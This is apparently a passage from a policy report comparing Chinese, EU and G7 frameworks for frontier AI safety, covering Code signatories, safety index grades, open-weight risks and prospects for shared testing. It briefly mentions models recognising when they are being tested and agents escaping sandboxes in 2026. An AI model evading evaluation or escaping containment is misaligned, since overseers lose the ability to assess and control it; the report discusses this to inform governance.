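The reusable documents mainly help with the EU Code's transparency chapter. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*, a signatory prepares its documentation before the model goes on the market and keeps the old versions. It generally has 14 days to answer requests for information from the AI Office or from companies building on the model. A Chinese company with a well-organised filing could probably meet these requirements without much new research.

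Copyright would take more work. A signatory must respect rights holders' reservations, try to prevent the model from producing infringing content, and provide a contact point for complaints, as UGGC Avocats notes. The Chinese standard for generative AI services also covers intellectual property, so the company should have some internal rules to build on. But if it collected European newspaper articles whose publishers had reserved their rights, a new policy wouldn't change the data it had already used.

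Several of the most important European documents have no counterpart in the Chinese filing:

- A Safety and Security Framework in which the company sets its own risk tiers.
- A Model Report explaining why the risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation are acceptable.
- Reports from independent evaluators who tested for those risks.
- A security goal naming the kinds of thieves that the company's defences must keep out.

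The company might have done some of this work privately, but the filing wouldn't show it. If it hasn't, it will have to start its safety chapter almost from nothing, and the evaluations will probably take far longer than all the translation.

### Has any Chinese developer signed the EU Code?

No major Chinese developer had signed the EU Code by September 2026. The European Commission's list that month had 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI was listed for the safety chapter only. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list. The Commission adds names as it confirms signatures, so a Chinese developer could have been added later in the year.

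Meta did not sign the General-Purpose AI Code either, so Chinese companies are not the only ones to stay out. But Chinese developers have also stayed out of another voluntary European code, on labelling AI-generated content. According to 张颖, about 190 organisations, including Meta, had signed it by early August 2026. No Chinese model developer was among them, and Lenovo was the only Chinese-owned signatory the article named.

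A provider that doesn't sign the EU Code has the same legal duties and must prove in another way that it meets them. xAI is in this position for transparency and copyright, where the European Commission expects it to use "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which a provider compares its own measures with those in the Code. The Chengdu company could, for example, use a different method to estimate the risk of a cyberattack, but it would have to explain why its method was at least as good.

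Signing the code mainly changes how the regulator checks a company. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus on whether signatories keep to the code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them. UGGC Avocats expects stricter controls for companies that don't sign. This is a good reason for a company new to European regulation to sign, because the code at least sets out what evidence the AI Office wants.

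According to 张颖, Chinese developers that embrace European rules could come into conflict with Chinese restrictions on exporting the weights of frontier models, while those that hold back face higher compliance costs in Europe and lose influence over the rules. The export concern is weak for models whose weights are already public but stronger for private ones, because the AI Office's evaluators can ask for the weights and source code whether or not the company has signed the EU code.

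A simpler explanation may be that Europeans can download an open-weight model whether or not its developer has signed anything, and that a developer with no office or assets in Europe may not expect the Commission to collect a fine. The risk is greater for a company such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services to European customers and needs their trust.

### How do DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba compare with the EU Code?

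The best public comparison comes from the indicator tables behind the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade AI companies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' published safety frameworks with measures in the EU Code. It found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so nearly all their entries were blank. The 2026 edition adds the general commitments that the three companies made through China's AI Industry Alliance:

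| Subject of the EU measures | November 2025 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | No public framework | No public framework, but a promise to assess misuse in "frontier fields" |
| Setting measurable limits | No public framework | No public framework, but a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Reducing risks | No public framework | No public framework, but promises to manage risk throughout a model's life and protect training data |

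These promises are much weaker than the measurable limits in the EU Code, because a company could choose almost any "baseline" and claim to have kept its promise.

Z.ai was a partial exception in 2025. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had 20 to 30 full-time technical staff working on safety, and it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify an outside body in that situation. Z.ai's answer suggests that it has an internal limit, but nobody outside the company can judge whether it is sensible.

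The grades were low in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D each. Z.ai said in that edition that it was developing a plan for existential risks. Six months later, the reviewers called leaving the matter to government guidance "complete passivity".

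Seven experts graded nine companies in 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded only some of the areas and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The experts used public documents and a survey, which Z.ai answered but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The institute gave them a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies purely by Western habits of disclosure. It also showed them the relevant parts of the EU Code, but only as background, so an F does not mean the experts found that a company would break the Code.

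The index's main weakness is that it rates what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work and can't verify the companies' claims. DeepSeek may have done better tests than its grade suggests, or its practice may be even worse than the little it has published indicates.

Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, which the experts judged mostly by how models behaved in safety tests. Both scored higher there than Meta, although Meta has published a detailed framework. This is some evidence that the two companies' low overall grades partly reflect missing documents rather than unsafe models. But the scores are weak evidence about catastrophic risks, because the standard safety tests for current harms don't show whether a company looked for dangerous capabilities before release.

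Mistral's result also shows why the grades are a poor guide to compliance. Mistral has signed the EU Code but had no public safety framework and received the lowest score. The AI Office can receive unpublished frameworks, so it could know much more about Mistral than the experts did.

A more detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It doesn't fill the gap for China, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no framework to score, and none of the twelve companies known to have published one by then was Chinese.

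The Chinese companies lack frameworks, but the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored did poorly. The median was 18 per cent, and scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A company that combined the best practice from all twelve would have reached only 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often made it hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept a commitment. They scored only documents, so a high mark doesn't prove good practice. If a Chinese developer published a framework as vague as the weakest of these, its grades might improve without its models becoming any safer.

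### Weights that nobody can recall

The Chengdu company's hardest problem is that it can't recall the weights once it has published them, and good documents would not solve that.

In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 warns that safeguards on open models can be removed, and it criticizes closed models in the same entry. It thus presents the two kinds of model as having different faults, rather than treating open models as more dangerous.

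The EU Code has no separate chapter on open weights and doesn't ban their release, but a signatory has to include its release strategy in its risk assessment and consider how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The safeguards must also withstand realistic attacks, including fine-tuning if attackers could use it. The Chengdu company would therefore need the kind of test that Tse and colleagues recommend, in which testers first try to remove the safeguards.

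Under its own framework, Meta already adjusts such tests to the way it releases a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta assumes that attackers will use the best available prompting techniques on a model they reach through Meta's servers, and that they will train an open-weight model further to change its behaviour. A Chinese developer could adopt the same rule without signing the EU Code.

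If the Chengdu model became dangerous after such retraining, the company would have to act before publication, for example by keeping the model on its own servers. An order from the AI Office to withdraw the model after publication would achieve little, because the company could take down its download page but not the copies already downloaded. The company would also have to rely on users, researchers or the press to learn of the incidents it must report.

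On the risk of safeguards being removed, the EU Code is more useful than version 3.0 of TC260's framework because it links that risk to a decision about release. Version 3.0 only describes the risk, so a developer can ignore the warning without breaking a commitment.

The EU Code is less convincing on security. A signatory must protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. This is reasonable, since anyone can download published weights for free. But the Code also drops the security commitment for any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. If the Chengdu company published a very strong model, European and American signatories could stop applying the Code's security measures to their weaker models, even though the company had never signed the Code.

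## Could the three systems recognise each other's safety work?

A developer that has tested a model for one system will want the others to recognise that work. The TC260 Framework, the EU Code and the Hiroshima Code have no procedure for doing so. Officials in Beijing and Brussels can read each other's documents, but each authority relies on its own rules and tests.

Interoperability is a matter of degree. At a minimum, two systems can share a vocabulary, so that people in both mean the same thing by "loss of control". They can also share test methods, so that a score in Shanghai is comparable with one in Brussels. One authority can accept reports written for another as evidence but still make its own decision. The most demanding arrangement is mutual recognition, in which each authority treats the other's tests or approvals as its own.

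### Shared vocabulary

The most progress has been in developing a shared vocabulary. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) set out a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, following a meeting in Singapore in May. Their companion report on AI agents lists ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs, making its identity traceable and being able to interrupt it, and describes the rules on each in the US, China, Singapore and the EU. TC260 asks for similar controls in version 3.0 of its framework, so a company could describe its precautions for agents in much the same terms everywhere.

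The Chinese legal scholar Hong Yanqing told China Daily that version 2.0 of TC260's framework responded to widely accepted concepts such as "trustworthy AI", and SESEC called version 1.0 well suited to international adoption. But people can use the same term for different principles. According to OhmyNews, the principles for trustworthy AI in version 3.0 include respect for national sovereignty, which few European engineers would expect the term to cover.

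There is still no common way to express how serious a test result is, so "high risk" could mean a likely but minor harm in one report and an unlikely catastrophe in another. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks have concrete thresholds, but they often leave "risk" undefined and don't explain how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards have well-developed terms for these concepts, but they are often abstract and change too slowly for frontier AI. The paper sensibly recommends combining the two.

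Common terms are useful for every risk. For loss of control, they may be the most that is feasible for now, because test scores are hard to trust when models can recognise that they are being tested. Common terms also allow incidents to be counted across borders. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by Chinese institutions, uses OECD data to show recorded AI incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect greater press coverage, but the Chinese institutions evidently found the OECD's figures usable.

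### The same cyberattack test in three cities

Suppose evaluators in Shanghai, Brussels and Tokyo test the same open-weight model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. They agree on the definition of the danger and use identical test networks, but they allow the model different numbers of attempts. The model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking in on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

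| City | Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 1 | 10% |
| Shanghai | 5 | 41% |
| Tokyo | 20 | 88% |

A reader comparing the three reports might think the evaluators had tested three different models. A shared method would have to specify the number of attempts, the hacking tools, the computing budget, the amount of human help, the definition of success, and whether testers should first try to remove the model's safeguards.

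Some of the tests and institutions needed for mutual recognition already exist. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a cyber test and run it on Chinese and American models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the US helped to set up, works on joint testing of frontier models, but China was not a founding member. Casper and Mindermann's priorities include harder cyber evaluations and tests of what an openly released model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. The three systems have not yet agreed on a testing protocol or on the score at which a developer should delay a release.

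In a statement published by Tsinghua AIR, scientists who met in London in April 2026 called on governments and developers to jointly set thresholds that would trigger testing before deployment and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted these thresholds backed by a legal compact rather than voluntary promises alone. They also wanted every leading AI jurisdiction to build its own capacity to test for cyberattack capabilities. China and the West would then run comparable tests separately, so neither would have to rely on the other's word.

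Even friendly testers have reasons to withhold the details of a cyber test, besides the risk that developers will train their models on the tasks. A realistic test may contain working attacks on unfixed flaws, and a criminal could use a full record of a successful run as instructions. A government agency's choice of targets can also reveal which weaknesses it knows about and which of its own systems it considers vulnerable.

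Testers could get around much of this by sharing the protocol and some retired tasks while keeping current tasks secret. They could then compare their secret tests by running them on open-weight models, which anyone can download. If testers in Shanghai and Brussels each tested ten of these models and ranked them in nearly the same order, each group would have some reason to believe the other's result for an eleventh. If the rankings differed, they could look for the cause without exchanging attack code.

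This comparison would be less reliable for the strongest closed models. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and two tests that agree on weaker models may disagree on a stronger one. It is still an easy place to start, because no developer has to share private weights.

Testers could also share their methods for isolating a model during a test, which would reveal much less than describing an effective attack. After the escapes of 2026, every laboratory has an interest in the others' sandboxes being secure, since an agent that gets out in one country can attack a computer in another. Casper and Mindermann list secure infrastructure for evaluations among the research topics.

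Shared tests work less well for biological misuse, because the questions can themselves be hazardous and a convincing laboratory study takes far longer than a simulated break-in. The London group suggested graded oversight modelled on biosafety levels, with authorities getting early access to the AI systems that could be most dangerous. A shared test for political content would be pointless, because the three governance systems have different standards for acceptable answers.

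### Accepting another system's report

Suppose Alibaba hires Shanghai AI Laboratory to test a new Qwen model for cyberattack capability and attaches the results to the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. The EU Code calls for independent evaluators, and a Chinese laboratory could in principle be one of them. The AI Office would want to know who paid for the test, what access the testers had and whether the Office could repeat part of the work. It would also have to consider whether the laboratory is independent, since it trains models itself.

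A good report might pass this scrutiny, especially for an open-weight model, because the AI Office could rerun the most important tests without permission. But there is no rule on which foreign reports count, what they must contain, or how the recipient must protect confidential parts. A European developer's Model Report would be even less useful in China, because filing there covers content that the report mostly omits.

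Incident warnings are probably best suited to this level of cooperation. Casper and Mindermann want shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI, and the London group called it "essential" for leading jurisdictions to have arrangements for sharing signs of such attacks. China is considering something similar at home. CNR reported that Tang Ning, of an alliance of Chinese cybersecurity companies, told state television that industry bodies could pass incident notices to security firms and their customers.

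A warning is useful even between governments that distrust each other. If Chinese officials reported that an AI agent was attacking hospital software through a particular flaw, a European hospital could check its own systems within hours, without having to judge whether Chinese regulation was good overall. A report that a model is safe requires far more trust, because the reader can't easily confirm that the model won't cause harm.

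### Mutual recognition

Neither the EU nor the G7 approves general-purpose models before release, so neither has approvals to exchange with China. The AI Office would also learn little from a Chinese filing number about a model's biological weapons or loss-of-control risks.

Mutual recognition has worked, within limits, for IT security. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, around thirty governments accept each other's security certificates for IT products, though mostly only at the lower levels of scrutiny. China is not a member. Countries that trust one another's checks on ordinary software still prefer to check the most sensitive products themselves, and a frontier model capable of attacking a power grid would be among those products.

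AI-generated images of child sexual abuse would be a better candidate for mutual recognition. Casper and Mindermann judge that the science here is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles are a lack of standardisation, limited adoption and easily removed safeguards. Governments that disagree about much else agree that this material is unacceptable. They could recognise one another's tests of training-data filters or of tools that detect such images, although the testers would need legal permission to handle the material.

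### Where could agreement come from?

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies | National standards bodies, including those of China and the G7 countries | Voluntary technical standards | Standards for AI terms and management, but no accepted test for dangerous capabilities |
| Singapore Consensus | Scientists, company staff and officials, as individuals | Research priorities only | A second edition in July 2026, with a companion on agents |
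| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, some of them Chinese | Nothing; it assesses evidence | Full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN member states and other participants | Nothing binding | A first meeting in Geneva in July 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join its founding agreement | Its own programmes and whatever its members agree | An agreement signed in Shanghai in July 2026 |
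| US–China AI dialogue | The two governments | Whatever both accept | An announcement in September 2026 |

Standards bodies are the best place to develop a shared test method, because China and the Western countries already belong to the same ones. They could standardise how many attempts a model gets in a cyber test and what the report must contain. They are less suited to deciding what score is too dangerous, because that is a political judgement. Certification under existing AI management standards shows that a company has certain procedures, but not that its model is safe.

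The Singapore Consensus has the broadest relevant mix of contributors, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, the EU AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety or security institutes. It is good evidence that specialists can agree on what to study, but weaker evidence that governments can, because everyone took part in a personal capacity and nobody from TC260, the CAC or the US government is listed. Concordia AI helped to run and write it, as it did the main Chinese framework for frontier models.

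Casper and Mindermann say their text is "not a policy document". They also argue that countries can share much of the research, except for sensitive intellectual property, while losing little or no competitive advantage. Their argument is convincing for sandboxes and incident forms but too optimistic for the best cyber tests, which governments may regard as secrets.

The International AI Safety Report has similar strengths and limits. Its summaries give officials in different countries the same account of the evidence, which makes it easier to discuss a test result, but no regulator has to act on the summaries.

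After the release of version 3.0, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that China wanted the United Nations to play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The World Internet Conference's report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also proposes a global system centred on the UN.

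Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the UN's progress. A scientific panel of 40 experts provides assessments. Governments discussed its preliminary findings in Geneva in July 2026, and more detailed assessments are to follow. The UN's great advantage is that it gives countries without frontier developers a voice, but this also widens the agenda. Yao gives as much weight to affordable computing and training for poorer countries as to safety, and a forum with all those tasks will struggle to agree on the details of a cyber test.

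The World AI Cooperation Organization could become more technical. According to the industry digest 网信产业动态周报, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement for China on 16 July. The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. The next day, Chinese government departments published an action plan on international AI cooperation that included joint work on rules, standards and safety governance.

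In version 3.0, TC260 describes the new organisation as an authoritative and open platform, and calls for closer alignment of development strategies, governance rules and technical standards (1.4). Chinese standards may therefore spread through the organisation. Whether Europeans would recognise the results depends on who joins, and Yao presents it as a platform for the Global South in particular. The organisation is also in tension with a declaration by the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes China, that rejected duplication in global AI governance.

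The US–China dialogue has the fewest members and the most power over frontier models. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents on 25 September. The next exchange was due by November, but neither government appears to have published a joint test or threshold by early December. OhmyNews wrote that technical talks had reached the stage of designing safety indicators and verification procedures. That would be important progress, but a Korean commentary is weak evidence of it. The EU and the other G7 members would also have to decide whether to adopt anything the US and China agreed.

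European proposals would work through different institutions. In 2025, Chatham House argued that the AI Office should tell the network of safety institutes and the OECD what it had learned from drafting the EU Code, and help regulators elsewhere build consistent rules. Yao wants to avoid "a closed rule system defined by a small number of countries". Each side thus tends to favour forums where it already has influence, which makes neutral standards bodies more attractive.

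### Export controls, sovereignty and secrets

TC260 includes the rivalry in its list of risks. In version 3.0's entry on export controls (2.1.4(c)), it accuses "individual countries" of deliberately obstructing the global AI supply chain. This obviously refers mainly to the United States, whose controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

The World Internet Conference's report makes the related complaint that export controls reflect a zero-sum attitude and make countries less willing and less able to cooperate on safety. This is plausible, but it doesn't mean China must refuse to cooperate until the controls end. The section on supply chains is one entry among many in version 3.0, which also calls for international work on catastrophic risks.

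China has started to build its own controls. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them related to AI, to its list of restricted technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Companies already have to register such exports in advance, including when they license a technology abroad, transfer it to a foreign owner, or do anything else the ministry later specifies.

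The open-ended last category could hinder safety testing. If a Chinese developer gave its private weights to a European evaluator, the ministry might treat this as an export. If the final rule also restricted publishing weights, testers in different countries would lose the models they can most easily compare.

Sovereignty is an obstacle mainly to the most ambitious forms of cooperation. A government that uses a foreign test method still decides what to do with the result. Under mutual recognition, it would let another country's regulator make part of that decision. The sovereignty principle reported in version 3.0 is therefore easier to reconcile with a common standard than with accepting a foreign approval.

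The Hiroshima Code has a particular handicap because it came from the G7, which China does not belong to. A Chinese company could follow the code's eleven actions, many of which are uncontroversial, but the Chinese government has little reason to accept the G7 as the author of global rules. If an international standards body took over the useful parts, Chinese officials could adopt them without endorsing the G7.

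Security officials may object even to narrower exchanges. In the article that HK01 summarised, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, listed monopolising industry standards as one way other countries restrain China's technology. He also complained that Chinese users of foreign AI products were leaking data abroad. An official with these concerns would scrutinise any proposal to send test records to Brussels.

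Some Americans are equally suspicious of China's diplomacy. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats China's campaign for global AI governance as a challenge to the American lead. On the day TC260 released version 3.0, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Western governments are also divided. Vice President Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris in 2025, so the United States might not join an agreement between the EU and China.

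### Would rivalry block narrow cooperation?

The best argument for working together on severe risks is that neither side can protect itself alone. A criminal in one country can download a model from another and attack a hospital in a third. The London scientists said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate because so much AI development happens there. Yao also allows for such cooperation by urging countries to set aside differences on development while drawing clear red lines on security.

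The two sides could cooperate on specific safety tests without agreeing on politics. For example, European and Chinese testers could use the same method to check whether a model can break into a network, even if they disagree on what it should say about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. They would have to limit the agreement to such tests, because a general statement recognising each other's "AI safety" work could seem to endorse Chinese censorship.

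But cyberattack, the most urgent of the severe risks, is an awkward place to begin because governments want the capability for themselves. A rival could learn from a detailed test result how strong a country's models are and perhaps how to defend against them. American officials are therefore unlikely to explain exactly what their cyber models can do, even to calm Chinese fears about them.

Rivalry will therefore probably prevent mutual recognition and any full exchange of results for the best private models. It is a much weaker reason to reject common methods for testing public models, advice on containing them, or warnings about criminal attacks, because none of these requires a government to reveal its most valuable secrets.

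Biological misuse may be politically easier to address in one respect, because neither government would benefit if a terrorist group started a pandemic. The London group proposed that governments coordinate mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, with manufacturers checking whether a customer had ordered part of a dangerous pathogen. Chinese, European and American companies could use compatible checks without seeing anyone's model, and the screening would still work if the dangerous advice came from an open-weight model that nobody could recall.
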